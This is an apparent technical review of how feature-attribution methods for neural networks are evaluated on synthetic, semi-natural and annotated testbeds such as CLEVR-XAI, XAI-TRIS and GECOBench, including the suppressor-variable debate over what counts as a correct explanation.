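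The unit tests exposed a clear software error. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no attribution. The implementation of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library, gave them attribution anyway, with a mean error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities, whereas DeepLIFT's inventors had intended it for the class scores before the softmax. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test without hand-set weights would probably have missed the problem.

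For images, Lee and colleagues used only trained networks, so we again can't be sure which features the networks use. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds, with every shape equally common on every background. Three gradient-based methods put about 95 percent of their attribution on the shape for a convolutional network but only about 70 percent for a vision transformer. We can't tell from these figures whether the transformer relies more on the background or the methods explain it less well.

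### Checking a trained network afterwards

The remaining option is to train a network normally and then look for evidence that it uses the intended features. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues do this with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the target object. If the network relied on other parts of the scene for questions about shape, size or material, restricting the test to colour questions should make the heatmaps concentrate more on the target.

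Arras and colleagues found little difference in mean mass accuracy between all simple questions and questions about colour. With the narrow mask, LRP scored 0.85 for all simple questions and 0.87 for colour questions. The corresponding scores were 0.58 and 0.64 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.71 and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.60 and 0.55 for SmoothGrad. They conclude that the network focuses mainly on the target whatever the question asks, so the masks are valid for all four question types.

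The argument is partly circular because it uses heatmaps to validate the masks used to evaluate heatmaps. If the network recognised shapes by their shadows, a method that always highlights objects rather than the floor would miss this and still score about the same on both sets of questions. LRP's stable score is evidence about the network only if LRP is already known to be faithful.

Accuracy provides better evidence for the colour questions. Because the eight colours are assigned at random, a network that ignored the target would be right about one time in eight, far below the actual network's 98.2 percent on all simple questions. Assigning colours at random tests the network in the same way as reassigning labels, but keeps every label correct. This argument doesn't apply to questions about shape, which a network could answer partly from the shadows.

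An intervention could test the network without relying on any heatmap. This would be especially easy for the photographs with artefacts, because the testers have an unstamped copy of every stamped photograph. They could run the network on both copies and see whether the answer changes from positive to negative. Neither copy would be out-of-distribution, because about half of the training photographs have no stamp. This comparison would show whether the stamp decided the answer for each photograph, whereas the bound on accuracy applies to the test set as a whole.

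## What counts as a correct explanation when features are correlated

When features are correlated, an accurate network may depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. Designers have to decide whether such a feature is important before they can draw a mask. Comparing a network's answers for stamped and unstamped photographs does not settle this, because a correct explanation may not need to highlight everything that can change the answer.

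### A feature that helps without being informative

The simplest case has two features,

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n,

where z is a signal, n is noise independent of z, and the label depends on z alone. We can think of x₁ as a microphone that picks up a voice and traffic, and of x₂ as a second microphone that picks up only the traffic. Nobody could predict the label from x₂ better than by guessing. Yet the best linear model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the traffic and recovers z exactly. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues analyse this pair of features in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023).

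Suppose z = 1 and n = 3. The input is then (4, 3) and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so Gradient×Input assigns 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. If both features average zero, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and the usual version of SHAP give the same two numbers.

Noise rarely cancels this neatly in practice. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a case where the label is +1 or −1, x₁ is the label plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation s₂. If the two noises have correlation c, the best linear classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. The suppressor, x₂, therefore gets the larger weight in absolute value whenever c·s₁ is greater than s₂. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 1 to −1.01. The best classifier that uses only x₁ is then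 right about 87 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for the best one that uses both features.

### Importance as association with the label

Haufe and colleagues regard the −3 as a false positive. They require a method to satisfy their "statistical association property", which allows it to give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They present this property as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

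Their reason is how people use explanations. A doctor checks whether a model relies on known symptoms, a scientist looks for unknown risk factors, and a bank customer wants to know what to change. All three assume that an important feature is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age could wrongly conclude that older people are at greater risk. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from the other features.

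In the microphone example, the output equals z, which is independent of x₂. When the traffic gets louder, both microphones record it and the output stays at 1, so it seems odd to say that the model bases its decision on the traffic.

Haufe and colleagues list many methods that assign importance to suppressors, including Gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and most versions of SHAP. They extend the criticism to tests of faithfulness. Removing x₂ makes the model less accurate, so pixel flipping gives a high score to a heatmap that highlights x₂. Such a test can't reveal the false positive because it relies on the same idea of importance as the methods it tests.

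An alternative is the Pattern method, which relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately. In the example, the output is correlated with x₁ but not with x₂, so x₂ gets zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extend this idea to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). Another option is whitening, which removes the correlations from the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several whitening methods on two-feature data and finds that only partial regression removes the suppressor's influence from the best model.

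### Importance as use by the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, start from the model instead. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers the algorithm takes as input. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the world. To explain the output, we should therefore ask what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

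Louder traffic changes both x₁ and x₂, but a broken second microphone changes only x₂. If that microphone records 0, the output rises from 1 to 4. An engineer would need to know this, but a heatmap that gives x₂ a score of zero would not show it. The intervention-based importance of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gives x₂ the disputed score, 1 − 4 = −3.

Janzing and colleagues also show that an explanation that follows the correlations in the data can credit a feature the model ignores. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. SHAP can divide this 0.5 between the features in two ways, depending on how it fills in missing features. Conditional Shapley values fill them in based on the known features, and give 0.25 to each feature, although the model ignores x₂. Interventional Shapley values draw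 them from their overall distribution regardless of the known features, and give 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Here x₂ is the reverse of a suppressor, because it is associated with the label but the model doesn't use it.

The association side's best reply is that the model alone doesn't determine what a score means. Suppose x₁ is a person's income, x₂ is an unrelated debt, and a lender's model is again x₁ − x₂. The heatmap for (4, 3) is again 4 and −3, but now x₂ is evidence about the person's finances. Haufe and colleagues argue that the same weights mean completely different things depending on how the features are related, so nobody can interpret them without knowing the data.

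People who think an explanation should describe how the model uses its inputs can accept this and still deny that the −3 is wrong. It correctly describes how the output depends on x₂. To interpret it, the user also needs to know whether x₂ is associated with the label, which can be found from the data without any model. Both sides can agree on what the model computes and on every correlation in the data, so the dispute is mostly about what a reader should be able to infer from a score.

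### The same heatmap can pass or fail

The two kinds of Shapley value and simple association give three different results for the microphones. In the table, z and n are assumed to be normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance.

| Question about each feature | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output depend on this input? (interventional Shapley) | 4 | −3 |
| How does learning this value change the expected output? (conditional Shapley) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
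| What does this value on its own indicate about z? | 2 | 0 |

We calculate the conditional values from the two orders in which we could learn the features. If we learn x₁ = 4 first, we expect z to be 2, half the total, and learning x₂ then corrects this to 1. If we learn x₂ first, we still expect 0, and learning x₁ changes this to 1. So x₁ contributes 2 or 1, and x₂ contributes −1 or 0. The suppressor still gets a score, so following the correlations in the data is not enough to satisfy Haufe and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that the interventional and conditional values coincide only when the features are independent.

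Suppose two testbeds score the same two heatmaps, ignoring signs. The first defines importance as association, masks only x₁ and uses mass accuracy. The second defines importance as use by the model and compares each heatmap with the intervention results, using the similarity score of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

| Heatmap | Association: mass accuracy | Model use: similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0.57 | 1.00 |
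| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Each heatmap is perfect in one testbed and mediocre in the other, and neither testbed has made a mistake.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found such a reversal with real data. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set them to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional values than with conditional ones. They then took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. Here, conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes from a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest.

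They conclude that the right choice depends on the application. This is sensible, but the result of the loan experiment was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is its weight and μ_i its average. The experiment measured the same quantity, because this is how much the model's output changes when the feature is set to its average.

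Haufe and colleagues also accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation. They give the example of a developer who wants to delete unused inputs and so needs a list of everything the model uses. For this purpose, omitting a suppressor would be the error. Even when a correct explanation is defined as one that identifies what the model uses, there is more than one way to test it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different criteria for faithfulness rank explanations differently, so the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation ranks highest.

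### XAI-TRIS: a testbed built on association

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues built a testbed based on the association criterion. They combined a signal with correlated noise so that a linear model could solve the task. Many explanation methods gave suppressors substantial importance, and methods based on Pattern did best.

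*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended this to non-linear problems. It has four problems with two classes each. Its 64 × 64 pixel greyscale images contain T- and L-shaped tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks.

- *LIN* shows a T near the top left in one class and an L near the bottom right in the other. The generator adds the shape to the background.
- *MULT* uses the same shapes and places, but the generator multiplies the background by a factor that depends on the shape.
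- *RIGID* shows a T or an L at a random position, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
- *XOR* shows both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class, both are brighter or both are darker. In the other, one is brighter and one is darker.

The mask covers the shape, slightly blurred at the edges. In LIN and MULT, it covers the positions of both shapes in every image, like the masks Zhou and colleagues used for watermarks.

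Each problem comes with three backgrounds. One is white noise, where every pixel is independent. Another is correlated noise, made by heavily blurring white noise. The third is photographs from ImageNet. The blurring creates suppressors because it gives a pixel just outside the shape almost the same noise as a pixel just inside it, so a network can subtract one from the other to cancel the noise, as with the two microphones.

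Except in MULT, each image is α·signal + (1 − α)·background, with signal and background first scaled to comparable strength. Clark and colleagues tried 20 values of α for each problem and background, looking for one at which the networks averaged at least 80 percent accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) on every problem, and a logistic regression (a linear model) on LIN only. The table shows the chosen α, with the range of accuracies across these models in brackets.

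| Problem | White noise | Correlated noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.03 (88–90%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.1 (86–94%) |
| MULT | 0.64 (86–100%) | 0.04 (89–99%) | 0.3 (91%) |
| RIGID | 0.575 (89–100%) | 0.375 (99.5–100%) | 0.6 (92–100%) |
| XOR | 0.1 (100%) | 0.1 (100%) | 0.2 (100%) |

Each dataset has 40,000 images, 5 percent of which are for testing. The evaluation uses only test images that all the models for that problem classified correctly. Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods and took the absolute values of the attributions. For comparison, they added four heatmaps that do not depend on the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters.

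Two of their three scores, precision and importance mass accuracy, are the same as rank accuracy and mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. The third uses the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the heatmap's relevance onto the mask:

score = 1 − OT(s, F⁺)/δ_max,

where OT(s, F⁺) is the average distance the relevance has to travel from the heatmap s to the mask F⁺, and δ_max is the greatest distance between two pixels, about 89. This score is lenient towards near misses. Relevance that lies 10 pixels from where it should be still earns about 0.89. Since the strongest suppressors lie close to the shape, mass accuracy is the better score for detecting them.

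### What the XAI-TRIS results show about the methods

Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often failed to significantly outperform random heatmaps and edge detectors. On RIGID and XOR with correlated noise, the Laplace filter, an edge detector, beat nearly all the methods. Scores were usually lower with correlated noise than with white noise, most clearly for mass accuracy on RIGID. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which are both based on Pattern, did well on LIN and best on XOR, where both shapes appear in fixed places, but worse on RIGID. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different heatmaps.

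The Laplace filter succeeds because the correlated background is so blurred that only the shape has sharp edges. The images also contain no irrelevant shapes, so XAI-TRIS, unlike CLEVR-XAI, is not selective. If the networks used only the shapes, a method that scores below the filter has still done poorly.

The accuracies suggest that the networks used more than the pixels in the shape. On LIN, accuracy rose from about 89 to 100 percent when the noise was correlated instead of white, even though the signal was also weaker. Averaging over a shape cancels independent noise much better than correlated noise, so the task should have become harder for a network that only added up the shape's pixels. The networks probably subtracted the surrounding background. If so, a faithful heatmap would have to show that background, and XAI-TRIS would count it as a false positive. The lower scores with correlated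 noise are therefore not evidence that the methods misdescribe the networks, although they are good evidence that the methods attribute importance to suppressors.

It is also unclear how much of the drop the correlation caused, because the signal strength, α, changed too. On RIGID, α fell from 0.575 to 0.375. XOR is the only problem with the same α for both kinds of noise. Clark and colleagues suggest fixing α as an alternative. They also warn that the shapes in RIGID stand out more than objects usually do in practice, and that a network may use only part of a shape, which should count as equally correct.

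### Features that are informative only together

XOR causes a problem for the association criterion. In both classes, each shape is brighter half the time and darker the other half, so a single pixel of the T has the same distribution in both classes and no association with the label. The statistical association property, which Haufe and colleagues state for one feature at a time, would therefore rule out any importance on the pixels that the XAI-TRIS mask marks as correct.

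Clark and colleagues avoid the contradiction by also counting features that are related to the label "by construction". A general rule that counts any feature that is informative together with others would readmit x₂, which is highly informative about z once we know x₁. XAI-TRIS can separate the two cases only because its designers know which pixels they added as signal and which as noise, and ordinary data doesn't include this information.

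Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that testing features one at a time is not enough, but their example does not quite show this. They take two independent fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂, each coded as 0 or 1, with the label Y = X₁·X₂, and state that neither flip alone is informative. In fact, X₁ alone is informative, because Y is 1 half the time when X₁ = 1 and never when X₁ = 0. An XOR label would support their point, because Y would then be 1 half the time whatever the value of either flip alone.

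Their solution is to use knowledge of what causes what. They illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise with standard deviation 10. In this example, 15 percent of patients have diabetes. If G is 129, the probability of diabetes is about 99 percent after 20 grams of carbohydrate but only about 0.03 percent after 100 grams, because the large breakfast already explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit.

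cc-Shapley values measure how much information a feature provides about the label when the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. Intervening on G breaks its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so C provides no information about diabetes and gets zero. The information in C instead raises the importance of G, which C helps to interpret. If we treat x₂ in the microphone example as a cause of x₁, the values are 1.5 and 0.

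This approach handles suppressors without testing each feature alone, but it requires a known causal graph. Martin and Haufe say it doesn't carry over directly to images, because the same pixel can represent different things in different images. Their definition also refers to the expected label, not to the output of a particular network. Two networks that use the features differently would therefore get the same explanation, so people who think an explanation should show which features a model uses could object that this one explains diabetes and not the network.

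### Salience as a rival account

Both sides assume that attribution scores mainly reflect either the label or the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question this using photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one set of networks with a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs, a second set with the watermark on half of the photographs of each animal, and a third with no watermarks. In the second set, the watermark is uninformative about the label but could act as a suppressor, since a network can detect the animal better by subtracting the watermark.

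They then used five methods to explain each network's output for test images with and without the watermark. They scored each explanation by dividing the average importance in the watermark's area by the average importance in the whole image. The score was much higher when the watermark was present, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence accounted for over 45 percent of the variation in the score, while its relation to the class in training accounted for at most 3 percent. The heatmaps resembled the output of a Laplace filter.

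A watermark can affect a network that was never trained on one. The third set of networks ranked a random dog above a random cat 90 percent of the time on clean images and 87 percent of the time when half of the images had watermarks, so a faithful heatmap could give the watermark some importance. But the networks trained on the misleading watermark depended on it far more. Their score fell from 92 to 79 percent when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Under either definition of a correct explanation, their heatmaps should have differed clearly from those of the other networks.

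## Realism: synthetic, semi-natural and natural evaluation data

The watermark experiment put an artificial mark on real photographs. Mixtures like this are a compromise, because testers need to know what a correct explanation would look like, which is easiest with artificial data, but also want their results to apply where people use explanations, which favours natural data. A testbed can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another, so a single scale from artificial to natural is too crude for judging the compromise.

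### Four parts of realism

Four questions cover most of what people mean by a realistic testbed.

- *Inputs.* Do the data have the lighting, occlusion, texture and correlations of the data that people use?
- *Task.* Would anyone want a network to do this?
- *Model.* Does the network resemble those in use in its size, architecture and pre-training (training on a large general dataset before the task itself)?
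- *Test conditions.* Does the tester explain the deployed model, on unmodified inputs, with settings that an ordinary user could have chosen?

Pixel perturbation starts with realistic inputs, tasks and models, but then tests the network on photographs with pixels removed, which are not realistic. The bird photographs with planted artefacts are real, but once the labels are random, the task is only to detect the artefact. The model in AttributionLab is unrealistic because nobody deploys networks with hand-set weights.

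### CLEVR-XAI, part by part

CLEVR-XAI's images are partly realistic. The lighting, shadows and occlusion are lifelike, but the objects have plain surfaces. The generator also picks shapes, colours and materials at random, so the scenes lack the kind of correlation found between cows and grass in natural photos. Arras and colleagues decided against a simpler toy task, sort-of-CLEVR, which has flat shapes.

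This choice leaves the shadows out of the masks. If the network uses a shadow to recognise a shape, a faithful heatmap scores lower for marking the shadow on the floor as relevant.

On simple questions, LRP places 4 percent of its relevance on the background and Integrated Gradients places 3 percent. Even if all of that relevance lay on shadows the network used, their scores would rise by at most 4 and 3 percentage points. Gradient places 34 percent on the background, so its score could rise much more, and the published scores don't separate shadows from bare floor. The check with colour questions doesn't settle the matter either, because a network asked for the colour of the small sphere still has to find the sphere and may use its shadow to do so.

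The task is less realistic than the images. People do want networks that answer questions about pictures, but not template questions about coloured solids.

The Relation Network is small, with 12 layers, and is trained from random weights. Arras and colleagues chose it because it performs well on CLEVR and consists of common layers, so that a complicated architecture would not obscure the comparison of methods. That is reasonable for a first test, but depth may matter. Other researchers had concluded that the heatmaps of LRP and Guided Backpropagation hardly depend on the weights in a network's higher layers, which would make the heatmaps unfaithful. Both methods did well on CLEVR-XAI, and Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem may become dominant only in networks with very many layers. If they are right, the good results for these two methods may not hold for very deep networks, which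 most need explaining.

CLEVR-XAI does best on test conditions, since the test alters neither the network nor the images, but its settings for the attribution methods are less realistic. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of most methods, along with ten ways of combining the three colour channels, and reported whichever scored highest against the ground truth, which an ordinary user doesn't have. SmoothGrad reached its 0.60 with 300 noisy copies of each image and a noise level of 0.05. With at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, which is closer to its inventors' advice, it would have scored at least 0.10 lower, little better than plain Gradient. LRP did very poorly when one of its two main rules was used in every layer. The published scores are therefore what each method can achieve with the right settings, and a user who has to guess the settings should expect worse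 results.

### Shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pages

Semi-natural data are natural data altered so that part of the correct explanation is known, as in BAM's images with pasted-in dogs. The designers control what they add and keep the texture, noise and internal correlations of the rest, which would be hard to imitate.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed simple shapes on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, which are crowded with tiny figures. They call their dataset synthetic, but only the shapes are. Each image contains a circle, a square or a triangle, either filled or empty, with a random colour, size, rotation and position, and the network has to identify which of the six kinds it is. Many shapes are very small, to challenge methods that produce coarse heatmaps. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test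 pages differ from the training pages. Four standard image classifiers reached about 99 percent accuracy: the 2010s convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG11, and the more recent Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Domeniconi and colleagues infer that the networks decide by the shape and that any relevance on the page is therefore an error. A network can't determine the class from the background alone, but it has to check the inside of a square to tell whether it is empty or filled, and the inside of an empty square is part of the page. If the mask covers only the drawn outline, it leaves out pixels that the network needs.

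They used the dataset mainly to test scores that need no ground truth. One of these, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how far the probability of the class falls. A heatmap that marks every pixel as fully important leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect result. Their own score, ARCC, combines three quantities:

ARCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD).

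Coherency is the correlation between a heatmap and a second heatmap computed on the image after masking it with the first. Complexity measures how much of the image the heatmap highlights. ROAD, used here without retraining, compares the class probability after removing the lowest-scoring pixels with the probability after removing the highest-scoring ones.

Domeniconi and colleagues applied ten attribution methods to the four networks and measured the cosine similarity, L·G/(‖L‖‖G‖), between each heatmap L and its mask G. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with this similarity. ARCC correlated most strongly and Average Drop least. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using that dataset's own scores as the standard. Average Drop was again last, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

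ARCC's lead on the Waldo pages may be partly due to the data. A uniform heatmap has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with a shape that fills 1 percent of the image, so when the shapes are small, a heatmap has to be small too to score well. ARCC explicitly rewards small heatmaps, and ROAD doesn't. Cosine similarity also favours heatmaps that fill the shape. A heatmap that evenly covers only a quarter of the shape, and nothing outside it, scores √(1/4) = 0.5, even if the network used only that quarter.

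Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. The pages are drawings, and the shapes lie on top of them without shadows or occlusion. Compared with CLEVR-XAI, the study uses more realistic networks but a less realistic task.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to magnetic resonance images of about 1,000 healthy adults. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that are markers of ageing and related brain diseases.

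To make the lesions, they blur random noise, turn it into black and white, and clean up the resulting blobs. They then sort the blobs by compactness. For a blob with area A and perimeter p, we can write this as

c = 4πA/p²,

which is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.38 for a strip six times as long as it is wide. Blobs above 0.8 count as regular and those below 0.4 as irregular. Each image gets three to five lesions of one type at random places in the brain, with softened edges, and the network has to say which type they are. The mask covers the lesions, and the score is the same as rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI.

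The network is VGG-16, pre-trained either on ImageNet photographs or to predict a person's sex from brain scans without lesions. Oliveira and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of it on the lesions, updating anywhere from the first block of layers to the whole network. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent except when they updated only the first block.

*EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform that includes the dataset, reports that networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more accurate, but those pre-trained on brain scans had better explanation scores. In the example Oliveira and colleagues show, the heatmaps after ImageNet pre-training also contain more of the brain's own structure, especially with Guided Backpropagation. The effect of pre-training remained after they corrected for differences in accuracy. A testbed whose network learns from scratch, as in CLEVR-XAI, can't detect such an effect.

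The cause of the effect is less clear. The attribution methods may work better on networks that were pre-trained on scans, or those networks may rely less on the surrounding tissue. Oliveira and colleagues point out that the tissue can act as a suppressor by helping a network subtract the background from the lesion. They define importance as association with the label, so their mask leaves the tissue out whether or not the network uses it.

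The mask may also cover more than the network needs. All the lesions in an image are of the same type, and the types differ in outline, so a network could classify the image by tracing the edge of a single lesion and ignoring the rest. Oliveira and colleagues observe that the heatmaps generally miss some of the lesions, but these heatmaps may accurately show what the network used.

More realistic inputs removed one weakness of simpler testbeds. On XAI-TRIS, an edge detector that ignores the network outscored nearly all the attribution methods on some problems. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reuses the lesion data and reports that edge detectors fail completely because the lesions are diffuse. The paper's own method, PatternLocal, did worse than most of the others because it scores whole patches of pixels, and lesions often cross patch borders.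 Integrated Gradients, Gradient and similar methods gave noisy heatmaps that only occasionally matched the lesions.

The brain scans are real, but adding artificial lesions to them makes the images unrealistic. The scans come from people aged 22 to 37, while the lesions imitate signs of ageing. In an old brain, lesions occur alongside other changes that a diagnostic network could use, but these lesions are unrelated to the rest of the brain. The task is also unrealistic, because doctors don't need a network to sort lesions by roundness.

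### Sentences that differ only in gender

Text can be altered more neatly, because a sentence can still read naturally after some of its words are replaced. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and rewrites each in female, male and non-binary versions. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The network has to identify the version, and the mask covers the gendered words.

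This design gives strong evidence that an accurate network uses the altered words. A network that ignored them would give the same answer to all three versions and be right a third of the time. An accurate network may still use the other words to interpret the altered ones.

In a harder variant, only the words that refer to the subject change, so the man in the example still touches the heart of his aunt. The task is selective because "aunt" is gendered but irrelevant. The network must identify the subject, so a faithful explanation might include words that reveal the sentence's grammar.

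Wilming and colleagues retrained different parts of BERT, a language model pre-trained on Wikipedia and other text. Its embeddings are the vectors that represent input words, and its attention layers combine information from different words. For comparison, they trained a network with a single attention layer from scratch. The table gives the test accuracies in percent.

| Network | Embeddings | Attention layers | All gendered words altered | Subject only |
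|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-C | frozen | frozen | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| BERT-CE | trained anew | frozen | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| BERT-CEf | fine-tuned | frozen | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| BERT-CEfAf | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| One-layer network | trained anew | trained anew | 99.5 | 85.1 |

The explanation scores were much less impressive. On the subject-only sentences, most attribution methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on the masked words. They did better when all gendered words were altered, no doubt partly because more words then count as correct. Integrated Gradients was the best method on every version of BERT. No method scored as well as a simple calculation of the covariance between each word and the label, which doesn't involve the network. This is unsurprising, since Wilming and colleagues define the correct explanation by association with the label, which is what covariance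 measures.

They attribute part of the shortfall to gender bias from pre-training. BERT may have learned to link kitchens with women, and an explanation could reflect that link even though kitchens are equally common in all three versions. Two results support this view. Scores rose when they retrained or fine-tuned the embeddings, and were higher still for the one-layer network, which had no pre-training.

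Bias is not the only possible cause in either case. The one-layer network is also far smaller than BERT, so its heatmaps may be easier to get right. BERT-CEfAf had the most layers adapted to the balanced sentences, yet it scored below BERT-CE and BERT-CEf when all gendered words were altered. If fine-tuning worked mainly by removing bias, BERT-CEfAf should have scored at least as well as the other two. A more direct test for bias would be to replace "kitchen" with "garage" and check whether the network's output changes.

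GECOBench is realistic in its sentences and its pre-trained model, BERT, although BERT dates from 2018. Wilming and colleagues call the task an academic problem with no immediate application.

### Natural data with human annotation

Natural data with human annotations avoid artificial tasks as well as artificial inputs. Dembinsky and colleagues found that comparison with a ground truth dataset was the most common kind of metric in their review of 362 publications. Of these, 119 proposed a version of it, 69 with human annotations and 50 with synthetic data. Another 75 proposed a version of the next most common kind, which perturbs the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest. These numbers count papers that introduced a metric or a variant, so they don't show how often people use each kind. The synthetic group is broad and includes BAM and the photo mosaics.

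Some annotators mark the words or regions that justify a label. Testers also reuse object outlines and boxes that others drew for a different purpose, as in the localization tests. In both cases, agreement with the annotation measures plausibility. In an example from Domeniconi and colleagues, every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A heatmap that correctly shows the network's use of the cross looks wrong to the user.

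Mismatches between heatmaps and lesions are easier to interpret when the lesions are artificial than when they are real and annotated. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study by Hofmann and others that compared LRP heatmaps of ageing brains with maps of real white matter lesions. Agreement between the two is encouraging, but where they differ, we can't tell from the lesion maps whether LRP failed or the network relied on some other sign of age. With artificial lesions, the designers at least know that nothing else in the scan predicts the label.

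Human annotations are still the right standard for some purposes. If the question is whether doctors will find an explanation sensible, the tester should measure plausibility. Annotations can also help find shortcuts such as the cross, if there is already good reason to trust the attribution method.

| Data | Known answer | Control | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (CLEVR-XAI, FunnyBirds) | Which features determine the label | High, for every factor in the generator | Usually low for inputs and task | The mask omits a cue that the network uses, such as a shadow |
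| Semi-natural (Waldo pages, brain lesions, GECOBench) | Which part was planted or altered | High for that part, low for the rest | High for most of the input, low for the task | The network uses the natural part to interpret the planted one, and the mask counts this as an error |
| Natural with annotations (PASCAL VOC, COCO) | What people consider relevant | Low | High for inputs and task | A correct heatmap of a shortcut gets a low score |

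### Whether realism and control must conflict

The table suggests a trade-off, but it isn't equally strict for all four parts of realism.

Testers can use a realistic model without giving up much control over the data. For example, they can run a large, modern network on synthetic images. But pre-training brings in associations that the designers didn't choose, as GECOBench illustrates, so controlling the test data doesn't fully control what the network has learned.

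Inputs can also become more realistic without a loss of control, because a renderer that produces better light and texture still works from a complete description of the scene. But as the light becomes more realistic, a mask of the object's outline misses more of the traces the object leaves elsewhere, in shadows and in reflections on its neighbours. A designer could render each scene with and without the object and put every pixel that changes into the mask. This mask would include the shadow, but also a patch of any shiny ball that reflects the object.

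A tester could also use a program that generates or edits photographs, for example to remove a dog and fill in the grass behind it, which avoids the grey hole. But such a program has no scene description to guarantee that only the dog has changed. The tester would have to check the rest of the picture for side effects and make sure that the network doesn't respond to traces of the editing.

Correlations are harder to handle. Suppose a designer makes CLEVR scenes more lifelike by placing a metal cube next to nine out of ten metal balls, and a rubber cube next to nine out of ten rubber ones. A network asked what the ball is made of might now use the cube to answer. The generator still controls everything in the scene, but the question no longer determines which object the network uses, so a mask of the ball could be wrong. To find out, the designer would have to change only the cube's material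 and see whether the answer changes. Designers can therefore add realistic correlations and still control the scene, but they can't fix the mask before testing the network.

The conflict is most serious in the choice of task. Designers can derive a mask from the data only if they know the rule that produces the labels, which is why the labels for the brain scans describe the roundness of lesions and not disease. But people mostly train neural networks for tasks whose rule nobody can write down.

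## Do results on one testbed carry over to another?

When nobody can write down the rule for a task, a testbed can help only indirectly. Testers find out which attribution methods work on tasks whose correct explanation is known, and users then apply the best ones to their own networks. This makes sense only if a method that ranks high on one testbed also ranks high with other data, networks and scores.

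### Where CLEVR-XAI contradicts earlier tests

Arras and colleagues conclude that LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were the most accurate methods on CLEVR-XAI, and Grad-CAM and Deconvnet the least. Deconvnet resembles Guided Backpropagation but also lets signals through units that were inactive in the forward pass. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their results conflict with three earlier studies.

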